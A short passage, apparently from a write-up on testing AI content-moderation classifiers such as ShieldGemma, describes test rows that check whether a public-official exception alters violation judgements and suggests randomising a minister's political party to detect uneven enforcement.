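The first two rows test whether the exception changes what happens to the post without changing the judgement of whether it breaks the rule. If the probability of a violation drops when the speaker is changed to a minister, the exception is affecting that judgement, as it did with ShieldGemma. The last two rows repeat HateCheck's test of quotation with a named official as the source. Under Meta's allowance, the private user's insult might also need human review if it had some public value.

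Tests should also vary the minister's party at random. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that giving a model a political persona shifted its expressed politics in a consistent direction, so testers can't assume they know a moderator model's political leaning. A classifier that holds one party's insults for review but removes the same words from another party applies the platform's exception unevenly, even if the written rule is neutral.
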